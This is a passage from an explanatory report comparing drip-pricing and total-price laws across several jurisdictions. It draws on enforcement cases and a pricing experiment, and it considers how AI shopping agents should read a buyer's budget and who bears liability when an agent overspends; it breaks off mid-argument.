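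The exception depends on the nature of the product, so a business can't qualify for it by adding a fee that is hard to calculate. An administration charge is the seller's commercial decision, and the CMA expects sellers to set such charges so that they can calculate the total in advance. The CMA also rules out mandatory delivery charges that vary with things the buyer neither knows nor controls, if the seller can't give a full total.

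Once the buyer supplies the missing details, the seller must show the total from then on. This helps an agent that needs a determinable total, meaning a final price or an upper bound it can work out before committing to buy. On a compliant UK site, the agent can often get one early by entering the dates, number of guests or delivery postcode. But the total price still excludes extras the buyer may want, such as hotel breakfast.

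### State rules in the US

California's SB 478 has covered most goods and services for personal use since July 1, 2024, so it applies to many purchases that the federal rule does not. The California Attorney General's *SB 478* explains that a listed price must include every mandatory fee except certain government charges and reasonable shipping costs. CEB, a legal publisher, reproduces the exact exclusions: taxes or fees that a government imposes on the transaction, and postage or carriage that the seller will "reasonably and actually" incur to ship a physical good.

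The supermarket in the sales tax experiment described earlier could therefore still display pre-tax prices for its toiletries. The law doesn't cover tips, because customers choose whether to leave them. It also leaves out fees that depend on later conduct, such as a penalty for returning rented equipment late.

Restaurants have an exemption under a later law, SB 1524, that lets them list a mandatory fee separately if they display it clearly wherever they show prices. A menu could list a $30 dish with a clear notice of an 18 percent service charge, which brings the cost to $35.40 before tax. An agent looking for dinner under $35 would have to read the notice as well as the price of the dish.

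Massachusetts regulation 940 CMR 38.00 has applied since September 2, 2025. The Attorney General's *Unfair and Deceptive Fees* defines the total price as the maximum a consumer must pay for a product, including all fees. Sellers may leave out shipping and government charges, but the government exclusion doesn't cover charges that a government imposes on the business and the business chooses to pass on.

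The regulation also affects when an agent can get a price. Sellers must disclose the total price before they require personal information, including billing information, with exceptions such as when they need the information to check availability. Before the sale, they must show the final transaction amount, including shipping and government charges, and make it the most prominent price. In principle, an agent can learn the total price without giving the buyer's card details, but it may have to go further into the checkout to learn the final amount.

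For hotels, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Guidance with Respect to Unfair and Deceptive Fees (940 CMR 38.00)* allows a nightly rate until the seller knows the dates or length of the stay. The seller must then show the price for the whole stay, though it may keep the nightly rate alongside. The $400 booking could begin as $195 a night and become $390 for two nights once the guest enters the dates. An agent has to notice the change of unit, or it could wrongly reject the $390 price as over a buyer's limit of $200 a night.

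The Massachusetts Attorney General's regulation treats food delivery differently. A delivery platform may advertise the menu prices that a restaurant sets without adding mandatory charges to the price of each dish. But whenever it shows any price, it must clearly display the maximum mandatory charges for completing an order, which gives an agent the information it needs. The regulation doesn't apply to air transportation by airlines.

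### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Canada's Competition Act has expressly addressed drip pricing since June 2022. It treats a price as misleading if buyers can't get the product at that price because of fixed obligatory charges. It exempts only amounts that federal or provincial law imposes on the purchaser, wording that Parliament tightened in 2024. Sellers may therefore leave out sales tax, but not a government levy on their business that they choose to pass on to buyers. The provision has no exception for shipping, so a fixed delivery fee that the buyer can't avoid appears to count as part of the price.

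Australia's single-price rule, section 48 of the Australian Consumer Law, applies when a business advertises part of a price. The business must also give a single figure for the minimum amount it can calculate at that time, including goods and services tax. It may leave out optional charges and delivery, but it must state the minimum delivery charge separately if it knows it.

The Australian rule requires sellers to state the minimum total price, while the US federal rule requires the maximum. The two can be the same when all the charges are fixed. When charges vary, the minimum is less useful for checking a budget cap, because the buyer may have to pay more.

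In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires a business that presents a product for purchase to give a price that includes taxes. The business must also give delivery charges or, if it can't reasonably calculate them yet, warn that they may apply. The UK's section 230 developed from these provisions and is stricter about including mandatory delivery charges in the total.

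For online purchases, the Consumer Rights Directive requires the seller to state the total price, including tax and delivery, before the consumer is bound by the contract. The consumer doesn't have to pay additional charges that the seller failed to disclose. The seller also needs express consent for optional extras and can't obtain it with a pre-ticked box. EU air services law requires airlines to show a final fare that includes unavoidable and foreseeable taxes and fees.

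In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the selling price of goods in returnable containers does not include the refundable deposit. The decision concerns the Price Indication Directive, which covers goods, so it is weaker authority for a hotel or rental deposit.

The European Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer protection online. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter. A proposal doesn't bind sellers until the European Parliament and the member states' governments have agreed on a text and the law has begun to apply, so in December 2026 the existing EU rules still determine what sellers must show.

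### The charges compared

In the table, "in" means the seller must include the charge in the price the law requires it to display. "May omit" means the seller can leave the charge out of that price but may have to disclose it elsewhere. The booking and resort fees are mandatory, the tip is voluntary, and the delivery row assumes the buyer has no free way to collect the product.

| Charge | US tickets and lodging | California and Massachusetts | US flights | UK | Canada | Australia | EU |
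|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking fee | In | In | In | In | In, if fixed | In | In |
| Resort fee | In | In | Not applicable | In | In, if fixed | In | In |
| Tax on the purchase | May omit | May omit | In | In | May omit | In | In |
| Delivery | May omit | May omit | Not applicable | In, if calculable | In, if fixed | May omit, but must state a known minimum | May omit, but must disclose |
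| Tip | May omit | May omit | Not applicable | May omit | May omit | May omit | May omit |
| Refundable deposit | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule | May omit | No express rule | No express rule | May omit for returnable containers |
| Optional extra | May omit | May omit | May omit | May omit | May omit | May omit | May omit |

The laws largely agree on booking fees, resort fees and optional extras. All seven columns support having an agent count mandatory fees against a limit. The choice of law matters most for tax, then for delivery. Most of the laws don't address deposits, which leaves the agent without guidance on one of the charges that can empty a buyer's account.

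The name of a charge doesn't determine its row. A restaurant "gratuity" that diners can't refuse is a mandatory charge, not a tip. The CMA expects the total price to include it. California's exemption for food businesses lets the restaurant keep it separate. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, that state has a narrower exemption for restaurant service charges based on party size, provided that the money goes only to service staff.

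### One hotel stay against a $400 limit

The two nights at $170, with $50 in resort fees and $54.60 in tax, give these results:

| Price the agent compares with the limit | Calculation | Amount | Under $400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base price | 2 × $170 | $340.00 | Yes, by $60.00 |
| Total price under the US federal rule, with tax left out | $340 + $50 | $390.00 | Yes, by $10.00 |
| Total price under a UK-style rule | $390 + $54.60 | $444.60 | No, by $44.60 |
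| Final price, with no optional extras | $390 + $54.60 | $444.60 | No, by $44.60 |

California and Massachusetts would also permit the $390 figure, and so would Canada if the tax fell on the guest. Australian and EU rules would lead to $444.60, although the hotel, dates and bill are the same in every case.

The disagreement affects many offers besides this one. If the agent applies the $400 limit to the final price, the room and resort fees can total at most $350.88 before the 14 percent tax. After the $50 in resort fees, that leaves $300.88 for the room, or about $150 a night. If the agent instead applies the limit to the lowest total that the US rule permits, the room and fees can total up to $400, and the guest could pay as much as $456 with tax. Any stay with a pre-tax total between $350.88 and $400 is a pivotal offer.

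The CMA points out that UK law applies to offers directed at UK consumers even when the business is abroad. A New York hotel could therefore show this stay at $390 on its American site and at the equivalent of $444.60 on its British one. If the agent compared the most prominent price with the buyer's limit, its answer would depend on which site it had opened.

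## What enforcement and experiments show about hidden fees

The hotel in that example followed the rules on both sites, and its two prices differed only because the rules differ. Some sellers break their own country's rules. An agent that trusts the first price these sellers show can misjudge an offer, no matter how it interprets the buyer's limit.

In the five cases below, regulators in three countries acted over charges that buyers did not see at the start or did not choose.

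| Seller | Charge | Buyers affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA and BSM driving schools, UK | Mandatory booking fee of £3 | More than 80,000 | £4.2 million fine and over £760,000 in refunds, April 2026 |
| Marks Electrical, UK | Optional services, already selected | Nearly 40,000 | £720,000 fine and about £600,000 in refunds, June 2026 |
| StubHub UK | Mandatory delivery and service fees | 51,350 | £889,200 fine and over £590,000 in refunds, June 2026 |
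| StubHub, US | Mandatory ticket fees | "Many thousands", with no exact figure | $10 million for refunds, April 2026 |
| Cineplex, Canada | Online booking fee of up to C$1.50 | No figure | Penalty of over C$38.9 million, September 2024, upheld January 2026 |

The facts are better established in some of these cases than in others. The three UK sellers admitted breaking the law, and each got 40 percent off its fine for settling early. In the US, StubHub neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026), so the agency's description of StubHub's website remains unproven. Cineplex, a cinema chain, contested its case before a tribunal and an appeal court and lost both times.

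### Fees that first appear at checkout

The AA and BSM driving schools belong to the same company. Between April and December 2025, new customers on their websites first saw a price without the £3 booking fee. The CMA found that they saw the full price only at checkout, after selecting lessons, choosing times and entering personal details. An hour's lesson in the UK costs about £36 to £40, so a learner with a limit of £40 could have picked a £38 lesson and paid £41.

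The average refund was about £9, so the average learner had paid the £3 fee about three times, once for each lesson package. An agent with a limit for a whole course of lessons would therefore have to add £3 for every package, and it would go further over the limit with each one it bought.

In *Hidden fees, real consequences*, the law firm White & Case puts the number of affected customers higher, at 90,000 or more. It also reports the CMA's finding that nothing about the websites had prevented the schools from giving a full price earlier.

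StubHub UK, a ticket marketplace run by Ticketbis, added mandatory delivery and service fees to some buyers' orders at the last stage of checkout. The average refund was about £10.33 per transaction, according to the CMA. Because only some buyers had to pay these fees, an agent couldn't have corrected the site's prices by adding a standard amount to each. It would have had to take each order to the last stage of checkout to learn what it cost.

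The American case concerns StubHub Holdings' pricing from May 12 to 14, 2025, the first three days the federal fees rule was in effect. The FTC alleges that StubHub's first two price displays often left out mandatory fees and gave no total price. An FTC post about its warning letter to a ticket seller that month describes "fulfillment and service fees" that buyers saw later in the transaction.

StubHub corrected its prices the day after it received the letter, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026). The FTC chairman writes that the National Football League was about to publish its season schedule, one of StubHub's busiest moments of the year, and that the complaint alleges executives thought the advantage of misleading buyers outweighed the risk of being caught.

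An agent can't assume that a page shows the total price as the law defines it just because the law has taken effect. StubHub UK's violations began on April 6, 2025, the day the UK rule came into force, and continued for eight months. The American site's alleged violations also began on the first day of the new US rule.

An agent that checks only the first price would also favor sellers that break the law. Suppose one driving school advertises a lesson at £41 with everything included, and another advertises £38 and adds £3 at checkout. With a £40 limit, the agent would reject the honest school and book the other one, though both charge £41.

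### Charges listed without a total

Some pages disclose the fees but don't show the total. StubHub's third price display in the US listed several fees and charges but no total price, according to the FTC. Returning customers of the AA and BSM schools saw the booking fee next to the initial price, but the sites didn't add the two together until the next page.

An agent can add up the listed charges, but it can't tell whether the list is complete, because the next page may add tax or another fee. The sum is therefore a minimum, so the agent can use it to reject an offer that is already over a limit but not to approve one that seems to fit.

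### Fees that depend on the buyer

Cineplex introduced its online booking fee in June 2022, the same month that Canadian law began to address drip pricing explicitly. Many customers paid C$1.50. Members of the Scene Plus loyalty program paid C$1, and CineClub subscribers paid nothing, according to CP24's *Cineplex aims to challenge latest drip pricing decision before Supreme Court* (2026).

Suppose someone asks an agent for two cinema tickets for under C$31, and the tickets cost C$14.25 each before tax. If the fee applies to each ticket, the pair costs C$31.50 for a customer without a membership, C$30.50 for a Scene Plus member and C$28.50 for a CineClub subscriber. An agent that isn't signed in to the buyer's account can't tell which price the buyer will pay, even if the page describes the fee accurately.

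Canada's Competition Tribunal found that contradictory and incomplete information on Cineplex's tickets page had deceived consumers. It set the penalty at the amount Cineplex had collected through the fee, according to the Competition Bureau (2024). The fee was at most C$1.50, so that amount implies at least about 26 million charges. The number of people charged would be smaller, since many probably paid the fee more than once.

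The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed Cineplex's appeal on January 21, 2026 (Competition Bureau, *Statement from the Acting Commissioner of Competition on appeal court's ruling*, 2026). The court agreed that customers could not get the advertised prices online because of fixed obligatory charges, according to Canadian Lawyer's summary, *Cineplex Inc. v. Commissioner of Competition*. The online price is the relevant one for a shopping agent because it can't avoid an online fee by buying at the box office, as a person might.

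Cineplex then applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. The court's docket in *Cineplex Inc. v. Commissioner of Competition* (2026) showed no decision as of early May 2026.

### Extras that are already selected

Marks Electrical, an appliance retailer, automatically signed up customers on its website for one or both of two paid services: taking away and recycling the old appliance, and unwrapping the new one and removing the packaging. The CMA found that between April and November 2025 the company had charged for these services without customers' express agreement. The average refund was about £15.

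Here the CMA applied a 2013 ban on charging for extras without express consent. The charges weren't drip pricing, because customers could have declined the services.

An agent with a £400 limit could make two opposite mistakes on a page that pre-selects a £15 service. It might reject a £390 washing machine because the basket comes to £405, even though removing the service would bring the order within the limit. Or it might buy a £380 machine for £395 and correctly report that it had kept to the budget, even though the buyer had paid for a service they never asked for. The agent therefore has to compare the contents of the basket with the request, as well as the final price with the limit.

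### Fees that change with the date or have a misleading name

A site could also mislead an agent by including a fee in its prices for some dates but not others, though none of the five cases depended on this. An agent that tested a holiday cottage's price for June and found no fee missing could still underestimate the price of a stay in January, so it would have to check the dates the buyer had asked for.

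Fees can also have misleading names. StubHub's US settlement prohibits the company from misrepresenting the nature, purpose or amount of any fee. Suppose a ticket site calls its own $12 charge a "city fee." The US federal rule lets sellers leave government charges out of the total price, so an agent that sorts charges by their labels would wrongly leave the $12 out of that total. An agent that checked the final price would include the $12 regardless of the label.

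### Cases still open in late 2026

On November 19, 2026, the CMA announced a provisional finding that three websites run by viagogo, another ticket marketplace, did not show buyers the total price upfront, including mandatory costs (CMA, 2026). The finding can still change before the final decision.

Norman (2026) reported in August, in *Trainline and Virgin Atlantic face watchdog's 'drip pricing' probe*, that the regulator is also investigating the rail ticket seller Trainline and the airline Virgin Atlantic over drip pricing. In November it was investigating Bannatyne Health Club and two travel companies, Secret Escapes and Caledonian Travel, but had not found that any of these three broke the law, according to EconoTimes' *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (2026).

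*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by mid-October the CMA had settled seven consumer cases since April and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. The total was a little over £5.7 million when the CMA announced the StubHub UK decision in June. The later fines may not all be for hidden fees, because the CMA uses the same powers against fake reviews and other practices.

### How common the problem is

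Enforcement cases can't be used to estimate how often the first price is wrong, because the CMA chooses them in several steps. In 2025 it reviewed more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors and found possible breaches of pricing rules in 14 of the sectors, as SCL's *CMA issues final price transparency guidance and launches first investigations* (2025) reports. It sent advisory letters to 100 businesses. It opened cases against only eight, five of them over hidden fees, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA settles second drip pricing investigation with its direct enforcement toolkit*.

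The letters don't establish a violation rate of one in four either, because the review also covered misleading countdown timers and an advisory letter is not a finding that a business broke the law.

The CMA reserves enforcement for "egregious breaches" (*Direct consumer enforcement*, 2026), so the published cases probably overrepresent plain violations by sizable companies. A small shop's confusing delivery charge may be just as much of a problem for an agent, but it is less likely to appear in a press release. The cases are more useful to a developer as a list of things to test for than as a representative sample of online shops.

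In 2023 research cited by the CMA, the UK's Department for Business and Trade found that 46 percent of online businesses used at least one dripped fee, not counting delivery. Service fees, such as booking and processing charges, were a particular problem for buyers because all of those in the sample were mandatory and almost three quarters appeared late in checkout.

That research predates the current UK rule, so the share may have fallen since. The 46 percent also appears to include optional charges, which sellers may lawfully leave out of the total price. The figure shows that sites commonly displayed a first price below the final one in 2023, but it doesn't measure the share of sites that break the law in 2026.

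The CMA's *Online retailers* (2026), an open letter dated November 2, reminds sellers to include mandatory delivery fees in the total price, almost 19 months after the rule took effect. The letter is also addressed to marketplaces, comparison sites and search engines, according to *UK competition regulator tells retailers to show mandatory delivery fees upfront* (Nordqvist, 2026). Many shopping agents get their first prices from these services, so an agent could receive a price that leaves out the delivery fee before it opens the seller's own page.

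Looking for the real price also takes time. When the FTC announced its final fees rule, it forecast that the rule would save consumers up to 53 million hours a year of searching for the total price of event tickets and short-term lodging. The forecast suggests that finding the total is a large part of the work people might want to hand to an agent.

### Regulators' own AI tools

The CMA has begun to use AI agents to look for breaches of consumer law. Its *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists "customised agentic AI to detect consumer harms at scale" among the technology the CMA is developing and deploying. The CMA also runs an Internet Lab, which simulates consumer journeys in priority areas and records the evidence to a forensic standard for use in live cases.

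The plan attributes the simulated journeys to the lab and the detection of harms to the agents, but it doesn't explain how the two work together. It therefore doesn't establish that AI agents are clicking through checkouts to look for fees added late. By July the CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) described "new agentic tools" as already helping to identify harms. A law firm's summary, HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), adds that the results help the regulator decide where to direct enforcement.

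The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) claims that such systems can detect breaches at "an unprecedented pace and scale", but it gives no figures for accuracy. The announcements of the three UK fines don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether these tools helped find the breaches.

Checking a site for fees revealed late in a purchase is similar to what a shopping agent has to do, because both tasks require the price at the start and at the end. But a regulator's tool can use an invented customer, since it only has to establish whether the seller left out a mandatory charge. A shopping agent has to find the amount that applies to a particular buyer's address, memberships and payment card. At Cineplex, a test with an invented customer could have exposed the fee without revealing what a CineClub subscriber would pay.

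### What late fees do to purchases

The enforcement cases show that people paid fees that were disclosed late, but not that the timing affected what they bought. A learner who knew about the £3 from the start might have booked the same lesson. To measure the effect of timing, researchers need two similar groups of buyers who see the same fees at different times.

In 2015, StubHub tested hidden fees on its US site, and Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021) analyzed the experiment in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. Before the test, StubHub included its fees in the prices it first showed. It randomly assigned half of its US visitors to see ticket prices alone, with fees added at checkout, while the other half continued to see prices with fees. The total cost of a given ticket was the same for both groups.

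Visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21 percent more than those who saw them upfront and were about 14 percent more likely to complete a purchase. Their average purchase was therefore about 6 percent larger (1.21 / 1.14 ≈ 1.06). They also bought better tickets, and the researchers attribute at least 28 percent of the difference in revenue to ticket quality.

Inexperience doesn't fully explain the result. The effect continued after a visitor's first purchase and also appeared among experienced users, who had paid StubHub's fees before. These buyers could know about a charge and still respond less to it when they couldn't see it, like the supermarket customers who knew the sales tax rate but ignored most of the tax while shopping.

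Records of visitors' clicks suggest this happened partly because fees revealed late in the purchase made tickets harder to compare. The prices on the listing page were not the prices people would pay. An agent can have the same difficulty. Suppose a buyer wants the best pair of seats for under $400 and the site adds 20 percent at checkout. A pair in row 5 is listed at $390 and a pair in row 12 at $330. An agent that filters by listed price chooses row 5, which costs $468 with the fee. Row 12 costs $396 with the fee, so only that pair fits the limit if fees count.

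A person who has already picked row 5 may pay the extra rather than start again. An agent can return to the listings and choose row 12, unless its developer has limited the number of steps it can take. The experiment's 21 percent figure comes from human visitors, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how much an agent would overspend.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence about StubHub's customers, but the experiment covered one site selling one kind of product. Some of the extra purchases might also have otherwise been made on other sites, since a visitor who saw full prices on StubHub could leave for a competitor that showed lower prices and added its fees later. Ferguson writes that StubHub had adopted transparent pricing about a decade before the 2025 rule and quickly abandoned it because of the competitive disadvantage.

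A law that applies to every seller removes that disadvantage, so its effect on total sales could be smaller than the experiment suggests. To check, researchers could compare Airbnb bookings in California, where SB 478 took effect in July 2024, with bookings in states without such a law, before and after that date. They would have to account for any change Airbnb made to its price displays elsewhere in the same period.

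### From late fees to a stated budget

Neither the regulators nor the StubHub researchers asked buyers what their budgets were meant to cover, and it can't be inferred from the refunds. The CMA ordered the driving schools to repay everyone who paid the booking fee under the unlawful display, including learners who noticed the £3 and didn't mind. In the US, StubHub's refunds go to everyone who bought tickets in those three days, whether or not they saw a total price on the first display. The number of people refunded therefore doesn't measure how many spent more than they intended.

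The experiment has a similar gap because StubHub's data record each purchase but not the amount the visitor had in mind. A visitor who spent more when the fees came late may have gone over a firm limit without noticing, stretched a loose one, or had no limit at all.

The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that an agent can't check an offer from the first price alone, unless the buyer's limit covers only the base price. Mandatory fees may be missing from the first price even where the law requires the seller to include them.

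Fees added late in checkout also make a buyer's past purchases a poor guide to what their limits mean. Suppose that last year someone set a $400 limit for tickets, chose some listed at $390 and paid $430 after the site added its fees. As with the approved $410 cart, the purchase doesn't show whether the limit left out fees or was flexible. The StubHub experiment adds a third possibility, that the buyer would have chosen cheaper seats if the site had shown the full price first. Before treating an old purchase as evidence of a preference, the agent would need to know what price the buyer saw when choosing.

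## When the pricing rules apply to the agent's own price quotes

Those enforcement cases concerned the prices sellers showed buyers. A shopping agent also shows buyers prices, so the company that runs it, called the provider here, may have to follow the same rules. The rules govern what the agent may say an offer costs, not what the buyer meant by a limit. An agent can quote a price correctly and still misread the buyer's limit, or the reverse.

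Suppose the agent reports that concert tickets cost $410 with fees and tax, then buys them for someone who wanted to pay $400 at most. Its quote was accurate, but it exceeded the budget. Another buyer's limit excludes fees and tax, and the agent tells her that two tickets cost $340. It has read her limit correctly, but its quote leaves out $40 in mandatory fees.

### When a chat reply is an "invitation to purchase"

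In the UK, a business must show a total price when it makes an "invitation to purchase", which means giving consumers information about a product's characteristics and price that lets them decide whether to buy. The consumer doesn't have to be able to buy at that moment. According to the CMA, a poster in a train carriage counts even if it doesn't explain where to get the product, and so does an advertisement with minimal or incomplete information.

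An agent that replies "The Grand has a double room for £170 a night" has named a product, described it and given a price. The CMA doesn't list shopping agents among its examples, but the pricing rules probably apply to this reply. The CMA does list price comparison websites and online marketplaces, and holds them responsible for the prices they present even though they aren't the seller. An agent that searches several shops and shows the results with prices does much the same job.

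One errand can involve several invitations to purchase, such as a shortlist, a comparison and a cart summary. The CMA expects the prices in each to include mandatory charges, so a provider can't make up for leaving fees out of the shortlist by showing the full total at checkout.

The price must also be "realistic, meaningful and attainable", which means that most consumers could buy the product for that amount. In one of the CMA's examples, a hotel misleads people if it advertises a weekend break with a "from" price based on midweek stays. An agent that took the midweek rate from a merchant's catalog and quoted it to someone who wanted a Saturday night would probably mislead them in the same way, even if the rate included every fee.

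A message without a price is not an invitation to purchase, so an agent could avoid making one by writing "I found two rooms within your budget" without the figures. The provider could still break the law by omitting information the consumer needs to decide. What the budget covers also affects whether the agent may write this sentence, because it affects whether the sentence is true.

### How far the US fees rule reaches

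The federal rule on tickets and short-term lodging prohibits "any business" from offering, displaying or advertising a price without disclosing the total price. The FTC defines a business as any person or entity that offers goods or services, including in mobile apps. The definition doesn't require the business to sell the tickets or rooms itself.

FTC staff confirm in the *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees Frequently Asked Questions* that the rule covers third-party platforms, resellers and travel agents. They add that intermediaries displaying a seller's prices must show the total price, and that sellers must give them the information to calculate it. The staff's answers don't bind the commissioners.

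Under this rule, an agent could describe the concert tickets as "$380 for the pair, before tax". It couldn't write "$340 plus $40 in booking fees" without also giving the total, because the buyer would have to do the addition.

The rule requires disclosures in an interactive medium to be unavoidable, so an agent can't put the total behind a link that the buyer may never open. If the agent gives its answers aloud, it has to say the total aloud too.

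If an agent's provider adds an unavoidable $5 fee to each booking, the total price of $380 tickets is probably $385. In the closest example from FTC staff, a seller passes a marketplace fee on to the buyer, and that fee belongs in the total. A monthly subscription to the agent is different, because the user owes it whether or not they buy any tickets.

The federal rule covers only tickets and lodging, so it doesn't apply to a laptop. But the FTC maintains that the FTC Act, which isn't limited to those industries, already prohibited the kind of deception the rule targets. State laws such as California's may also apply.

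### Who runs the agent, and who pays for it

The law is clearest when a retailer runs the agent. If a driving school's chat assistant quotes £38 for a lesson and adds a £3 booking fee at the end, the school has made a misleading invitation to purchase, as it would have on a web page. A US hotel whose assistant leaves the resort fee out of its quote also breaks the fees rule.

The retailer also can't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer service software promised a price the airline did not want to offer (Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*).

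An independent agent that earns commission from merchants resembles a price comparison site or a travel agent. In the UK, the agent's provider is responsible for the prices the agent shows. The seller may also be responsible if the agent markets the product in the seller's name or on the seller's behalf. The CMA advises sellers to give such businesses the pricing information the law requires and to check that they comply.

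The provider may struggle to find the total, which de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could rarely work out without opening a cart. An agent that can't find the total could open a cart, ask the buyer for dates or a postcode, or describe the product without a price. Repeating the merchant's incomplete figure is risky because both regulators put duties on the business that displays the price as well as the one that supplied it.

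Commission also gives a provider a reason to read budgets loosely. If "under $400" means before tax, more expensive offers qualify and the commission may be larger. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) covers the broader risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" and steers people toward products that are more profitable but suit them less. It presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that agents already do it with budgets.

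The law is less clear when the agent's provider earns money only from the user. Such a provider has no stake in the sale and works more like a personal assistant than an advertiser. The CMA wrote its pricing guidance for businesses that advertise, market, sell or otherwise promote products, and the provider could argue that looking up a price on request is none of these. But the definition of an invitation to purchase depends on the information the consumer receives. The rules would presumably still cover a comparison site that charged its visitors a subscription.

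It is similarly unclear whether the US rule covers this provider. Its text seems to, since the provider offers a service and displays a price. But the FTC staff's answer about intermediaries concerns those that display prices on behalf of the seller, and this provider displays them on behalf of the buyer.

A provider can avoid the problem by quoting the total price, whoever pays it, and including tax even where the law allows sellers to leave it out. Even if the provider is not making an invitation to purchase, general consumer law prohibits it from misleading its users, who are also its customers.

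### The UK guidance on AI agents

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) applied that general law to AI in March. It holds a business as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

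The CMA advises businesses to train and test their agents before using them, check the results regularly with human oversight, and correct problems quickly. Three of its four example uses of an agent involve prices. For instance, an agent that runs a marketing campaign should give accurate prices that include "all unavoidable charges", and one that handles customer service should answer questions about prices accurately.

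The example closest to a shopping agent is a deal comparison service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest deals that match. The CMA expects the results to match the customer's search criteria, and the service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links it has with suppliers. If the agent keeps including deals that don't match, the business should quickly refine its prompts or workflows.

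A spending limit is one of those criteria, but the CMA addresses businesses and does not explain how they should interpret one. In its earlier example, a £25 lamp has a £5.99 delivery charge. If a customer asks for a lamp "under £30", the service must make clear that the total is £30.99, but the lamp matches the request only if the customer meant the limit to exclude delivery.

The phrase about unavoidable charges comes from the marketing example and concerns what a business tells the public. A reader could combine it with another example and conclude that a match must fit within the limit with all unavoidable charges included, but the CMA doesn't draw that conclusion.

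On November 24, the day Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK, the CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer protection law applies to agents people use for their own errands, as it does to any other product. When people sign up for an agent and use it, the business must give them clear information, must not mislead them or leave out key information, and must offer fair terms. This helps settle whether general consumer law covers an agent whose only income comes from its user.

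The CMA also works on agents with the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of October 30, outlines how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On November 16 the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of companies launching these agents.

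### Who pays when an agent overspends

A buyer gets little benefit from an accurate quote she never sees. Suppose an agent has standing permission to spend up to $400 and buys the concert tickets overnight for $410. In the morning, the buyer objects that her limit included tax. She could try to get her money back from the ticket seller or the agent's provider.

#### The buyer and the seller

Her contract with the seller falls under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent broadly, as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to an action without human review. The definition long predates today's AI, but a shopping agent that buys without approval seems to fit it.

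*Section 14*, as enacted by the Massachusetts legislature, allows the two sides' electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the US policy group Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that shopping agents can probably enter into binding transactions for their users. The ticket seller can therefore probably keep the $410.

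That conclusion is only probable, because section 14 removes the objection that no human looked at the order but doesn't address an agent that goes beyond its user's instructions. The buyer would have a better argument if the seller had known her limit, for example from a payment mandate that capped the order at $400 including tax. If the mandate recorded only "$400", the seller could reply that it had read the figure as a limit before tax.

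She might also try the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, which lets an individual escape the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it, so a buyer who had already been to the concert would not qualify.

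The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as a significant exception to the rule that agents can bind their users, but it may not help much with a misread budget. The section is designed for someone who types 20 tickets instead of 2 on a seller's automated site. The buyer here typed what she intended, and her agent misread it. The Act leaves such errors mostly to the general law of mistake.

The section fits better when the retailer runs the agent, because the buyer is then dealing with the other side's software. She would still have to show that she made the error, perhaps by forgetting to write "including tax". It is unclear whether a court would treat such an omission as an error.

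#### The buyer and the provider

Her claim against the provider depends largely on the terms she accepted. The Forum reports that providers can use contracts to disclaim responsibility for purchases from other merchants, but that terms placing all responsibility on users may be unenforceable if a court finds them unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. A contract also can't remove the right to correct errors under section 10. In the UK, the requirement for fair terms could limit similar disclaimers.

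The CMA goes a little further in its research paper, which describes an imaginary agent that shops and manages household finances within limits the user sets. For this agent it suggests safeguards such as mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". These are only examples, and they give the user no right to a refund. The provider could also deny that the agent went outside its instructions, since $380 before tax is under $400.

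Even if the provider accepts that its agent was wrong, it may disagree with the buyer about how much she lost. If she would have bought the tickets anyway, her loss is the $10 she spent over her budget. If she would have stayed at home, her loss is the full $410, less whatever she can get by reselling the tickets.

An approval screen makes most of these arguments harder for her. Someone who saw $410 and tapped "approve" can't easily claim that she had no chance to correct the error. The Forum's recommendations to providers include confirmation prompts, alerts, caps on purchase size and logs of the agent's actions. A $400 cap would have stopped this order only if the developer had programmed it to count tax.

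Logs may also matter to regulators. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that at an event on September 25, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson described agents as tools and objected to companies using humanlike language about them to avoid liability. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need records of who authorized a task, what permissions they gave and what limits the agent enforced.

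These were remarks at an event, not a new rule, and they followed security incidents rather than disputes over shopping budgets. But the same records would help in the concert ticket case if they were detailed enough. If a log showed only a $400 limit and a $410 charge, the purchase would look like an overspend whatever the buyer had meant. The provider would also need to record whether the agent had counted tax against the limit, and on what basis.

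## Should an agent read a budget by the legal definition of price?

A provider that logs why its agent did or didn't count tax needs a reason to put in the log. The law is one candidate. Regulators have already worked out which charges belong in a price, so the agent could read "under $400" as a limit on the total price that local law requires sellers to show. No published work seems to make this case in full, but three premises would support it:

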